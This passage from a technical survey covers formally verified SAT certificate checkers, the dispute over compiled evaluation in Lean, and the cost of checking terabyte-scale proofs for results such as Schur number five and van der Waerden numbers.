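The certificate appears only in the theorem's condition, so the theorem holds regardless of where the certificate came from. The checker in the standard distribution of the proof assistant Lean has a theorem of exactly this form, which *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) identifies as `verifyCert_correct`.

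The proof is by induction on the steps of the certificate and uses the previous section's argument that every accepted step preserves satisfiability. If F has a solution, so does the set of clauses that the checker stores after any number of steps, so the set never contains the empty clause.

The RUP case needs a smaller induction because the checker goes through the hints in a loop. Throughout the loop, any assignment that satisfies the stored clauses and makes the new clause C false must agree with all the values set so far. This holds at the start, when the checker has only made the literals of C false. It still holds after the checker processes a hint clause with all but one literal false, because the checker sets the remaining literal to true and the assignment must also make it true to satisfy the clause. When the checker reaches a hint clause whose literals are all false, no such assignment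 can exist, so every solution of the stored clauses satisfies C.

This argument is about sets of clauses, but the checker in Lean is a program that keeps an array of clauses, an array of values and two caches for unit propagation. As Szeider explains, its soundness lemmas apply only if both caches are empty before a step and every stored value comes from a one-literal clause that is still in the clause array. The proof has to show that each step restores this condition.

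A soundness proof cannot be completed for a checker that does not clear its temporary values between steps, because such a checker can report that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. For example, the two clauses "x or y" and "x or not y" are satisfied when x is true. Suppose a certificate correctly adds the clause x. To check this, the checker sets x to false, the first clause forces y to be true, and the second clause is then false. If the checker does not clear these two values, the second clause still looks false at the next step. The certificate can then add the empty clause with the second clause as its only hint, and the checker accepts it.

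The proof assistant checks the proof, so users don't have to read it. They still have to trust the proof assistant, and someone has to read the statement of the theorem, including its definitions of a formula and a satisfying assignment.

### From a theorem to a program people can run

A theorem about a function in a proof assistant doesn't automatically cover the program on a user's computer. Someone has to turn the function into executable code, add code that reads the files and prints the verdict, and compile the result. A bug in any of these steps could produce a wrong verdict. When testing a checker written by AI agents, Philipp swapped the calls that end the program after an acceptance and after a rejection. The proof assistant still accepted the soundness proof, although the program now printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The theorem for the final version of that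 checker also covers the choice between these calls and the parsing of the input file.

Verified checkers differ mainly in how much of this gap they close. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) describes an early one, SHRUTI, which checked resolution proofs. SHRUTI's soundness theorem, proved in the proof assistant Coq, is about the function that performs a resolution step.

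One of the two LRAT checkers by Cruz-Filipe and colleagues uses ACL2, a theorem prover whose functions are also Lisp programs. Its main theorem applies only once the certificate is in memory, so the proof doesn't cover the code that reads the file and converts it into Lisp data. In a test, the checker confirmed 68,667 added clauses in less than nine seconds. DRAT-trim, which is unverified, took slightly less time to check the original DRAT proof and convert it to LRAT.

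Peter Lammich used Isabelle/HOL to verify two checkers. One is gratchk, described in *The GRAT Tool Chain*. An unverified program, gratgen, first adds hints to a DRAT certificate, and gratchk then decides whether to accept the certificate. DRAT-trim and the LRAT checkers divide the work in the same way. On formulas from the 2016 SAT Competition, gratgen and gratchk together were faster than DRAT-trim alone.

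Isabelle's code generator produced the executable version of gratchk, so users have to trust that generator and a compiler. Lammich's later checker, lrat_isa, reduces the amount of translation they have to trust. The proof in *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* covers the checker's LLVM code, which a compiler then translates into machine code. It also covers the parser, which is checked against a formal grammar of the DIMACS format. lrat_isa accepts only RUP steps and deletions, but few current solvers write anything else.

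Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen went furthest with cake_lpr. They wrote it in CakeML, a programming language formally defined in the proof assistant HOL4. CakeML's compiler has a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. Tan, Heule and Myreen combined that proof with their own proof of the checker to get a theorem about the executable file. If a user runs cake_lpr on a formula file and a certificate file and it prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", then the formula file contains a valid DIMACS formula and that formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem also rules out crashes, although the program may stop if it runs out of memory. The theorem depends on CakeML's formal models of the processor and the operating system, which may not match the real ones.

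The checker in Lean is part of `bv_decide`, which Böving, Bhat and colleagues (2025) presented in *Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting*. `bv_decide` is a tactic (a command that tries to prove a statement automatically) for statements about bit-vectors. According to Lean's documentation, the tactic negates the statement, translates it into a circuit and then into clauses, and runs CaDiCaL. If CaDiCaL finds a solution, the user gets a counterexample. Otherwise CaDiCaL writes an LRAT certificate, which the verified checker checks. Each translation has a correctness proof in Lean, so the user doesn't have to trust the translation or the solver. Böving and colleagues used the tactic to verify more than 7,000 statements from the LLVM compiler.

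| Checker | Proof assistant | What the proof covers | What users still trust, besides the proof assistant and the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL2 LRAT checker | ACL2 | Checking a certificate already in memory | File reader, Lisp compiler |
| gratchk | Isabelle/HOL | The checking algorithm | Parser, code generator, compiler |
| lrat_isa | Isabelle/HOL | The LLVM code, including the parser | LLVM compiler |
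| cake_lpr | HOL4 | The machine code, including input and output | Models of the processor and operating system |
| Lean's LRAT checker | Lean | The checking function | Lean's compiler and runtime |

### Turning a certificate into a theorem

The first four checkers in the table print a verdict. This is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a formula is unsatisfiable, but a mathematician may want to use the result inside a larger proof. Szeider points out that a theorem inside a proof assistant can serve as a lemma, unlike a verdict. There are four main ways to get such a theorem.

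A proof assistant can replay the certificate through its kernel, turning every step into an ordinary proof step that the kernel checks. This adds nothing to the trusted base, but the proof grows with the certificate. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has a command, `lrat_proof`, that works this way for certificates with only RUP steps. *PBLean* (2026) tried this for pseudo-Boolean proofs and found that it does not scale beyond small instances.

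**Reflection.** A user can prove once that some function returns true only for prime numbers. To prove that 7,919 is prime, it is then enough to run the function on 7,919. A verified checker works in the same way, since its soundness theorem has the form "if the function returns true, the formula is unsatisfiable". To prove a particular formula unsatisfiable, the user only has to establish that check(F, P) returns true. In Szeider's tool lrat-catcher, the complete proof is one line,

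```
checkLrat_sound cnfStr lratStr h
```

where the first name refers to the soundness theorem, the next two to the formula and the certificate, and `h` to a proof that the check returned true. The kernel can produce `h` itself by evaluating the function step by step according to its definition. This also adds nothing to the trusted base, and Lean's tactic `decide` works this way. But kernels evaluate slowly, so the method only suits small computations.

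Lean's `native_decide` tactic compiles the checker, runs it as an ordinary program and records the result. `bv_decide` uses the same mechanism. According to Lean's documentation, if the compiled program returns true, Lean adds an axiom stating that it did, which the kernel accepts without proof. The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and its runtime, the supporting code that compiled programs need while they run. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, has a similar feature called `native_compute`, but it adds no axiom, so you can't tell from a theorem's list of axioms that it depends on compiled code.

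A user can run a separate checker and write its verdict into the proof assistant as an axiom. A group led by Bernardo Subercaseaux did this in 2024 when they formalised the theorem that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. They ran cake_lpr on the certificates and recorded its verdicts in Lean. A user of this theorem doesn't have to trust Lean's compiler to check the certificates, and cake_lpr has a stronger correctness proof than any compiled Lean program. But the user has to trust the code that turns the verdict into an axiom. Szeider notes that no proof connects the two, so a bug in this code could make Lean accept a statement about a formula that cake_lpr never checked. With compiled evaluation, the soundness theorem refers to the exact formula that the checker read.

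### The dispute over compiled evaluation

Lean's developers have argued for years about whether proofs should rely on compiled code. In 2022 Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, wrote that he deeply regretted adding the feature. He argued in the discussion thread *Type theory of lean 4* (Cheval, 2022) that the compiler is large, contains many bugs, and is much less tested than an established compiler such as gcc. Some of its bugs can be exploited to prove false statements. Proofs that use it are also much harder to recheck with an independent program, which would need its own fast way of running Lean code. De Moura wanted to ban such proofs from Mathlib.

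Mario Carneiro, who wrote `lrat_proof`, agreed to the ban for most of Mathlib but defended the feature. He argued that people should be able to choose how much they trust a result, as long as they say what they are trusting. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard added that mathematicians already accept computations with much weaker guarantees. His example was a theorem about sums of three primes. For numbers below 10³⁰, its proof relies on special-purpose code that perhaps only its authors have looked at.

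Carneiro raised a different objection in *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025). Lean lets programmers tell the compiler to replace a function with other code, usually for speed. In general, Lean doesn't check that the replacement computes the same thing. Anyone who trusts compiled evaluation therefore also trusts every such replacement in every library that the computation uses. Carneiro used such a replacement to "prove" a false statement. He disguised the result as a use of `bv_decide`, and nothing in the list of axioms looked suspicious.

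Henrik Böving replied that `bv_decide` only uses replacements from Lean's own core code, a fixed set that people can review. Carneiro suggested that the kernel could check small certificates instead. Böving answered that this would help almost nobody, because the tactic also has to repeat the translation into clauses, with tables of up to hundreds of thousands of entries. Nearly all the problems he had seen were too large for that. The official guide, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, similarly calls uses inside tactics such as `bv_decide` "generally trustworthy".

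People have found several cases where compiled code disagrees with Lean's logic. One example in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025) calls a function that reads an internal counter of how much work Lean has done. In Lean's logic, two calls to this function must return the same number. In the compiled program, the counter changes between the calls, so `native_decide` "proves" that the numbers differ. These two results contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

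The security company Trail of Bits found another case while testing an AI tool for code review, and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains the bug, which was in a function that extracts part of a text. If the starting position is extremely large, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days.

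These examples show that de Moura's concern was justified, but each uses a program written specifically to trigger a mismatch. `bv_decide` always runs the same checker, so someone who supplies a false certificate controls only the data it reads. To get a false theorem, they would have to find a certificate on which the compiled checker and its definition disagree.

Lean has since made it easier to see where a theorem relies on compiled code. Until early 2026, all such theorems listed the same general axiom, so a reader couldn't tell a use of `bv_decide` from any other. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced that each computation would get its own axiom, which states the exact result and includes the tactic's name. The change arrived in March with *Lean 4.29.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). For example, the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem lists an axiom with `native_decide` in its name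 next to Lean's three standard ones. A theorem may now list thousands of these axioms, but Szeider notes that they all depend on the same compiler and runtime.

The list doesn't show every way compiled code can matter. *count-catcher* (2026) turns certificates for the number of solutions of a formula into Lean theorems, and loads its checker as a precompiled library. Its soundness theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. But when Lean loads the library, it doesn't check that the compiled code matches the definitions in those theorems.

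Avoiding compiled evaluation doesn't remove all risk, because kernels have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). An independently written checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, so it could be used to recheck proofs, but an attacker could have combined the bug with a separate one that nanoda's developers had only recently fixed. Independent checkers can't recheck proofs that rely on compiled evaluation, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. For a SAT certificate, however, the user can run lrat_isa or cake_lpr, which share no code with Lean, on the same file. This rechecks the claim that the formula is unsatisfiable, but not the Lean theorem.

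In *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), Carneiro said that fully trusting compiled programs would require something like CakeML, which he did not expect for Lean. He thought it more realistic to restrict and track the replacements. De Moura had earlier suggested a second compiler, used only for proofs and so much simpler that verifying it would be feasible.

### What each level of trust costs

Szeider compared several of these methods on the same certificates. One 276 MB certificate proves that if every pair of 22 points is joined by a red or blue line, there are always either two red triangles that share a side or nine blue triangles that all share one side. The table shows the computing time and peak memory use for each method.

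| Method | Result | CPU time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | Verdict from a verified checker | 0.72 s | 0.03 GB |
| lrat-check | Verdict from an unverified checker | 2.77 s | 0.04 GB |
| cake_lpr | Verdict from a checker verified to machine code | 8.26 s | 8.93 GB |
| lrat-catcher, reading in blocks | Lean theorem | 13.1 s | 1.58 GB |
| lrat-catcher, reading the whole file | Lean theorem | 24.6 s | 4.41 GB |

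The fastest program in the table, lrat_isa, is verified, so a correctness proof doesn't have to make a checker slow. The comparison slightly favours lrat_isa because it read a compact binary version of the certificate while the others read text. When lrat-catcher read the binary version, it took 10.8 seconds, about 15 times as long as lrat_isa. Lean takes up about 1.5 GB of lrat-catcher's memory before it reads any certificate.

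cake_lpr, which is proved correct down to machine code, took about 11 times as long here as lrat_isa and used more memory than any other method. The proof removes the compiler from the trusted base, which may justify the eight seconds for someone who needs the verdict for a safety case. A mathematician who needs a theorem could use the Lean import, which took only a few seconds longer than cake_lpr.

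Replay through the kernel is the only one of these methods that produces a theorem without trusting any compiled checker, but it failed on a much smaller certificate. Szeider tested `lrat_proof` on a 63 MB certificate for the pigeonhole formula with ten pigeons and nine holes, and `lrat_proof` ran out of memory on a machine with 811 GB. lrat_isa checked the same proof in 0.14 seconds using 0.01 GB of memory, and lrat-catcher turned it into a theorem using 3.24 seconds of CPU time and 1.52 GB of memory.

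## What does checking cost when certificates run to terabytes?

The largest certificate in the previous section's comparison was 276 MB. Some mathematical theorems rest on certificates several million times larger. At that size, the checker's speed is only part of the problem, because someone also has to write the certificate, store it and get it to anyone who wants to check it.

### Three record computations

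A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether the natural numbers can be split into two parts so that neither part contains a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they can't. A split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, and anyone can check it in a second, but none exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The formula for 7,825 has one variable per number, whose value gives the number's part, and two clauses per triple, which rule out putting all three numbers in the same part.

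Heule and colleagues divided this formula into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. The DRAT certificate came to almost 200 TB. They checked all of it, but it was too large to share, even after their best compression reduced it to 14 TB. Instead, they published 68 GB of files describing the case splits. With these files, anyone could regenerate the certificate in about 13,000 CPU hours (hours of work for one core) and check it in another 16,000. Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to the files was dead.

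The next record-size proof was ten times larger. Schur number five is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour. Heule showed that it is 160 in *Schur Number Five* (2017). The computation had 10,330,615 cases and took 14 CPU years, or less than three days with 2,400 copies of the solver. The compressed DRAT certificate took up 880 TB, and the LRAT version 2,180 TB. Heule ran a verified checker on the whole LRAT certificate and put the tools and parts of the proof online.

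The third computation is for the empty hexagon theorem from the previous section. Mathematicians had known since 2006 that every large enough set of points, no three on a line, contains an empty convex hexagon. In *Happy Ending* (2024), Heule and Scheucher proved that 30 points are always enough, using a method of splitting the problem that runs efficiently on thousands of cores. For *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024), Subercaseaux's group solved all the cases again and passed each certificate straight to the checker cake_lpr without storing it. When Szeider repeated the computation in 2026, the solvers produced 174 TB of certificates for 312,418 cases.

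### One certificate per case, and one for the cases

All three computations used cube-and-conquer. A splitting program builds a tree of cases by branching on variables that simplify the formula a lot. Each case is a cube, a list of literals that the solver assumes to be true. An ordinary SAT solver then solves the formula under each cube. The cubes are independent, so thousands of machines can work on them without communicating. Splitting can also save time on a single core. On one part of the Schur problem, Heule found total time was lowest with around 10,000 cubes.

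Suppose the splitting program branches on x and, where x is false, also on y. This gives three cubes:

- x
- not x, y
- not x, not y

For each cube, the solver writes a certificate that no solution of the formula makes all the cube's literals true. This proves the negation of the cube, which is a clause. The three clauses here are "not x", "x or not y" and "x or y".

One more certificate has to show that the cubes cover every case, which they do exactly when the three clauses together are unsatisfiable. Resolving "x or not y" with "x or y" gives x, which contradicts "not x". If the third cube were missing, only "not x" and "x or not y" would remain. Setting x and y both to false, which is the missing case, satisfies these two clauses, so no valid certificate for the cover would exist.

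The cover certificate is tiny by comparison. When the cubes come from a tree, it needs one fewer resolution step than there are cubes. For Schur number five, it took up 3 GB.

A third kind of certificate covers changes to the formula before the split. In the Pythagorean problem the two parts are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues assigned the number 2,520 to one of them. The five colours in the Schur problem are interchangeable too. Justifying the clauses that break this symmetry required adding almost a million clauses, but the justification takes up only 35 MB.

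Heule connected these pieces with two standard Unix programs. He used `diff` to compare the formulas that the checker had read with the intended ones, and `cat` to join the ten million proved clauses into the formula for the cover check. These programs and the scripts around them are part of the trusted base. The theorem about the checker does not cover mistakes in them, such as checking one cube twice and never checking another.

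### Where the time and space go

Checking the original Pythagorean triples proof took less than half as long as finding it, but certifying Schur number five took more than twice as long as solving it. The table gives the times in CPU years.

| Computation | Solving | Adding hints | Checking | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | 4.0 | – | 1.8 | almost 200 TB (DRAT) |
| Pythagorean triples, verified recheck | 1.4 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 389 TB (GRIT) |
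| Schur number five, 2017 | 14 | 20.5 | 15.6 | 2.18 PB (compressed LRAT) |
| Van der Waerden number w(2;3,18), 2026 | 0.46 | – | 0.12 | 25.9 TB (LRAT) |

Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp did the recheck in the second row and describe it in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016). The original check used an unverified program, and they wanted to confirm the result with a verified one. They regenerated the certificates for the million cubes, added hints and checked everything, including the cover, which took 12 minutes to check. Their solving time is much lower than the original, probably because it excludes the search for a good split, which took 21,900 of the original 35,000 CPU hours.

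Adding hints took longer than solving in both computations that needed it. Solvers that write LRAT themselves have removed most of this cost.

However, hints make certificates larger. In the recheck, the certificates grew from 175 TB to 389 TB. Heule could compress LRAT files to about 30% of their original size, but the 2.18 petabytes is already the compressed size. Downloading that much data at one gigabit per second would take about 200 days.

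Heule and colleagues thought that regenerating the Pythagorean certificate was probably less of a burden than downloading and decompressing many terabytes. The cube files made this reasonable because they preserve the result of the compute-intensive search for a split. They also compress very well, since a tree of cubes needs only one stored literal per cube.

A checker's memory use depends mostly on how many clauses it has to hold at once, so checking a huge certificate doesn't necessarily take much memory. The verified checker in the recheck never used more than 67 MB, while the program that added the hints used up to 1.59 GB because it worked backwards through each certificate.

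### Checking while the solver runs

A solver can send its certificate to the checker through an operating system pipe, which passes one program's output directly to another. The checker reads and checks each step as it arrives, so the certificate doesn't have to be stored as a file. If both programs run on the same machine, nothing has to cross a network either. If the checker falls behind, the pipe fills up and the solver has to wait.

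Streaming only works well with LRAT. A checker without LRAT's hints would have to repeat much of the solver's propagation, and the usual conversion from DRAT to LRAT needs the complete file. Streaming also rules out trimming, which works backwards from the end of the proof, so the checker must check every step.

Several verified checkers can read a certificate from a pipe, but they only produce a verdict, whereas Szeider's lrat-catcher produces a Lean theorem. The simplest way to get such a theorem is to give Lean's verified checker the whole certificate at once, but that takes about 16 GB of memory per gigabyte of certificate. Splitting the problem into smaller cubes doesn't always solve this. In one of Szeider's computations the median certificate was 38 kB and the largest was 16.8 GB, and someone who receives a finished certificate can't split it again.

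lrat-catcher therefore divides the check itself. The stored clauses are enough to rebuild the rest of the checker's state, so the tool can save them as a snapshot and continue from there later. Suppose that a certificate has three pieces and that the snapshots between them are S₁ and S₂. The checks of the three pieces establish:

1. If S₁ is unsatisfiable, so is the original formula.
2. If S₂ is unsatisfiable, so is S₁.
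3. S₂ is unsatisfiable.

Together these prove that the original formula is unsatisfiable. Nobody has to trust the snapshots, because each statement is about whatever clauses the snapshot contains. If a damaged S₁ doesn't match the clauses the checker holds after the first piece, the first check fails.

When the certificate is a stored file, the tool compiles each piece separately, so after an interruption it only has to repeat the unfinished pieces. Szeider deleted the results for four of six pieces in a small example, and Lean rebuilt exactly those four and reached the same theorem. Szeider also damaged snapshots and pieces of the certificate in ten ways, and none led to a theorem.

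When the certificate comes through a pipe, lrat-catcher reads it in blocks and keeps the state in memory. The data can't be looked up afterwards, so lrat-catcher represents it in Lean's logic as an unspecified function that gives the content of each block. The soundness theorem holds for every such function, so if the checker derives the empty clause from the blocks, the formula is unsatisfiable whatever they contain. Because the function has no definition inside Lean, the compiled code that reads the pipe can't contradict one. This code has 171 lines and is part of the trusted base, along with the compiler and the runtime.

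### Removing deleted clauses

Lean's checker stores clauses in an array, each at the position given by its identifier. Deleting a clause leaves its position empty, and identifiers keep rising, so the array grows with the length of the certificate even if the solver keeps few clauses. In a 491 GB certificate, at most 0.2% of the clauses the solver added were in use at any one time.

lrat-catcher can compact the array by removing the empty positions at regular intervals. The remaining clauses then have new identifiers, so a separate program rewrites the identifiers in the rest of the stream. An error in that program can make the check fail but can't produce a false theorem.

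Szeider tested this on two certificates from the same family as the 276 MB example, all about triangles that share a side. The 58.7 GB certificate shows that colouring every line between 20 points red or blue always gives three red triangles that share a side or seven blue triangles that share a side. The 491 GB certificate shows the same for 29 points, with two red triangles or thirteen blue ones.

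| Certificate | Compaction | CPU time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.7 GB | none | 3,110 s | 4.87 GB |
| 58.7 GB | 41 times | 3,000 s | 2.28 GB |
| 58.7 GB | 2,668 times | 11,300 s | 2.17 GB |
| 491 GB | none | 22,900 s | 23.0 GB |
| 491 GB | 879 times | 33,200 s | 3.67 GB |

On the smaller certificate, occasional compaction halved memory use without measurably slowing the check, while very frequent compaction took almost four times as long and saved little more memory. On the larger certificate, compaction increased CPU time by 45% but reduced memory use to less than a sixth. Szeider estimates that without compaction, a 27 TB certificate of this family would not fit into the test machine's 811 GB of memory.

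Compaction doesn't help much in cube-and-conquer, because the checker starts afresh with every cube and few empty positions accumulate. For the 16.8 GB certificate, compaction only reduced memory from 2.34 to 1.80 GB and almost doubled the checking time.

For the problem with the 58.7 GB certificate, the solver alone took 294 minutes. When lrat-catcher checked the solver's output during the search, both programs finished after 347 minutes, 18% later. Checking the stored certificate took under 11 minutes with an unverified checker, 43 with cake_lpr and 54 with lrat-catcher, so even the slowest check took less than a fifth of the solving time.

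### Hundreds of thousands of cubes

Szeider used lrat-catcher for several complete theorems, in which Lean also checks that the formula expresses the mathematical problem. The largest is w(2;3,18) = 312. This van der Waerden number is the smallest n for which every red and blue colouring of 1 to n contains three equally spaced red numbers or eighteen equally spaced blue ones. Tanbir Ahmed had computed it in 2010 in 13.6 CPU years. Szeider split the problem into 909,558 cubes, then split each of the nineteen that exceeded a 24-hour limit into 256 smaller cubes. The solvers produced 25.9 TB of certificates, none of which remain on disk.

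The ratio of certification time to solving time varied between these theorems. The times below are in CPU seconds per gigabyte of certificate, calculated from Szeider's totals.

| Theorem | Certificates | Solving | Checking and import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey number R(4,4) = 18 | 85.5 GB | 273 | 137 |
| Placements of ten queens that attack a whole 19 × 19 board | 566 GB | 217 | 139 |
| w(2;3,17) = 279 | 2.78 TB | 290 | 144 |
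| w(2;3,18) = 312 | 25.9 TB | 562 | 151 |

Checking a gigabyte of certificate took about the same time in every computation, but producing one took up to two and a half times as long in some as in others. The longer a solver takes to produce each gigabyte, the smaller the checking time is relative to the solving time. Certification added about a quarter to the solving time for w(2;3,18), but almost two thirds for the queens.

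A fifth theorem, from the proof of Keller's conjecture about filling space with cubes, is an exception. Its import took 199 CPU hours, four times as long as solving. The certificate for the symmetry breaking, which came before the problem was split into subproblems, took 180 of those hours, and the subproblems took the other 19.

In the biggest run, on the empty hexagon problem, lrat-catcher checked all 174 TB without a failure. Checking took about a quarter of the solving time on a sample of the cubes, and Szeider's cautious estimate for the whole run is 21%. Szeider does not claim that this run proves the hexagon theorem.

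The reason is that the earlier version of lrat-catcher, which Szeider used for the hexagon, had a single function to stand for the incoming data of every certificate. Each certificate needs its own function, since their first blocks differ. Lean stores its records of the checks as axioms, and with a shared function these axioms state that the same data refutes many different cubes. They can't all be true together, so a theorem that depends on them is worthless. The current version gives every import its own function, but Szeider kept none of the certificates, so repairing the theorem would mean solving all the cubes again. The mistake is in how Lean recorded the results and gives no reason to doubt that each certificate passed its check.

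### When nothing is kept

The hexagon run shows a practical disadvantage of streaming, which keeps only a record that the check succeeded. If someone later finds a bug in the checker or the code around it, the whole run has to be repeated. A stored certificate only needs to go through the corrected checker, which takes much less computing time. For w(2;3,18), rechecking stored certificates would take about 1,100 CPU hours, while starting again takes about 5,100.

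Sceptics who solve the problem again don't need the old certificate, though, because any valid certificate for the same formula proves the same thing, even if it comes from a different solver. Szeider argues that streaming makes such a repetition easier because it needs neither terabytes of disk space nor much memory. But it still needs a computing cluster, so most people who want to rely on w(2;3,18) = 312 will have to believe that Szeider ran the programs as described.

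Keeping the cubes seems a sensible compromise when finding the split took a lot of computation, provided somebody maintains the archive. For Pythagorean triples, the 68 GB of cube files would have saved a sceptic more than half of the original work, but nobody maintained them.

### Solvers that share clauses

Cube-and-conquer needs a good split in advance. Other parallel solvers run many copies on the same formula and let them exchange learned clauses. If one copy uses a clause that another learned, its certificate is incomplete on its own, because that clause appears neither in the formula nor in the certificate's earlier steps.

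One approach is to combine the records of solvers that share clauses into a single certificate. Szeider reports that Michaelson, Schreiber and colleagues did this in 2025. Each clause needs an identifier that no other solver uses, and the clause has to appear before every step that depends on it. A single checker then has to read the work of all the solvers, so checking can fall far behind solving when the solvers run on a thousand cores.

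Dominik Schreiber had avoided this in 2024 by checking during the search, with an unverified companion checker that read CaDiCaL's LRAT output as the solver wrote it. This spreads the checking over the same machines as the solving and leaves no huge file behind. Each checker then needs confirmation that a clause from another copy of the solver has already passed a check there, so the trusted base grows to include the way the checkers exchange this confirmation. Szeider expects that dividing certificates into pieces could also work when several solver processes write them in parallel, but has not tried it.

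### Checking a certificate without reading it

Even a streaming checker has to read the whole certificate. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*. The certificate stays on the solver's machine, where a program called the prover responds to the checker's random queries about it. The checker rejects a wrong certificate with high probability.

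The questions rely on turning clauses into polynomials whose value is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For the clause "x or y", this polynomial is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Suppose the proof derives x from "x or y" and "x or not y". The step is correct if the two premises are never true while the conclusion is false, so the following product has to be 0 whenever x and y are 0 or 1:

(1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)) · (1 − (1 − x)y) · (1 − x)

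If x is 1, the last factor is 0. If x is 0, the product becomes y(1 − y), which is 0 for both values of y. The protocol combines the corresponding products for all steps of the proof. It evaluates the polynomials at random numbers from a large finite range, so a polynomial that should be zero but isn't will rarely give 0.

The checker's time grows linearly with the size of the formula, plus a tiny term for the length of the proof. In return, the prover has to do more work. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, provers took around 150 times as long as the solver PicoSAT. The checker must also either query two provers that can't communicate or assume that the answers don't depend on earlier queries. Czerner and colleagues point out that it can't verify either condition, so the protocol protects against errors but not against deliberate attacks.

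The owner of a certificate may want to keep it secret because it could reveal how a commercial solver works or details of a confidential design. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover convinces the checker that a certificate exists without showing it. The formula is public. ZKUNSAT, by Luo and colleagues, was the first practical method for this. The prover commits to every clause in encrypted form, so it can't change them later, and then shows that each resolution step is valid without revealing the clauses. The checker still learns the number of steps and the size of the largest clause.

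Memory is the main obstacle. ZKUNSAT accepts only steps with two premises, but a learned clause usually comes from a chain of resolution steps, so the prover must also commit to all the intermediate clauses. Karthikeyan and colleagues ran ZKUNSAT on 510 proofs for formulas from the 2002 SAT Competition. It certified 220 and ran out of its 32 GB of memory on the other 290.

Checking whole chains at once saved memory, but revealed how long each chain was. Karthikeyan and colleagues solved this by giving all chains the same length, for example 16, padding short chains with steps that change nothing and cutting long ones into pieces. This certified about 62% more proofs than ZKUNSAT and used less than a quarter of the memory for the same number of proofs. However, the formulas date from 2002, and the method is still far from handling a terabyte certificate.

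### How long do certificates have to be?

When the 200 TB proof appeared, the blog post *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (2016) connected it to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had made in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three literals per clause. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant δ > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some formulas with n variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms whose running time is at most

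2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The exponent still grows almost as fast as n, but it eventually falls below δn for every δ.

This also means that every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula has a certificate of subexponential length, since a record of the algorithm's run can serve as one. Under Cook and Reckhow's definition, even a meaningless string of that length would do, because the checker is allowed more time for longer certificates and could run the algorithm itself. The hypothesis never ruled out such certificates, since it was about the time needed to find an answer, and short certificates can exist even if nobody can find them quickly.

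*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the result to other problems. If a program can check a "yes" answer in t steps, an algorithm can decide the question in 2^(O(t/√(log t))) steps, so a "no" answer has a certificate of that length. Translating the problem into a 3-SAT formula would not give this bound, because the best known translation produces about t · log t variables, and the extra log t factor would cancel the savings.

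Much shorter running times may be impossible. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990, is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. They still consider the conjecture plausible. It too is about running time, so it leaves open whether shorter certificates exist.

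None of this affects the known lower bounds for resolution. Haken proved his theorem about pigeonhole formulas without assuming the hypothesis. Efremenko and Itsykson (2025), in *Strong ETH Holds for Bounded-Depth Resolution over Parities*, mention a stronger bound by Beck and Impagliazzo for regular resolution, a restricted form in which no path through the derivation resolves on the same variable twice. For any ε > 0, some formulas with n variables need regular resolution proofs of length 2^((1−ε)n), close to the total number of assignments.

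The new algorithms get around these bounds because they count solutions with algebra instead of deriving clauses. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with the clauses "x or y" and "y or z", which have five solutions. Counting would be easier if the clauses shared no variable, so the method replaces y in the second clause with a mixture, (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is an adjustable number. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause contains only z, so the method can count each clause's solutions separately and multiply them, which gives 3 · 1 = 3. It also calculates the slope, −2, and extrapolates back to T = 0, where the value is 5. For an unsatisfiable formula, the result would be 0. A record of this calculation is a valid certificate, but no LRAT checker could read it because it contains numbers instead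 of clauses.

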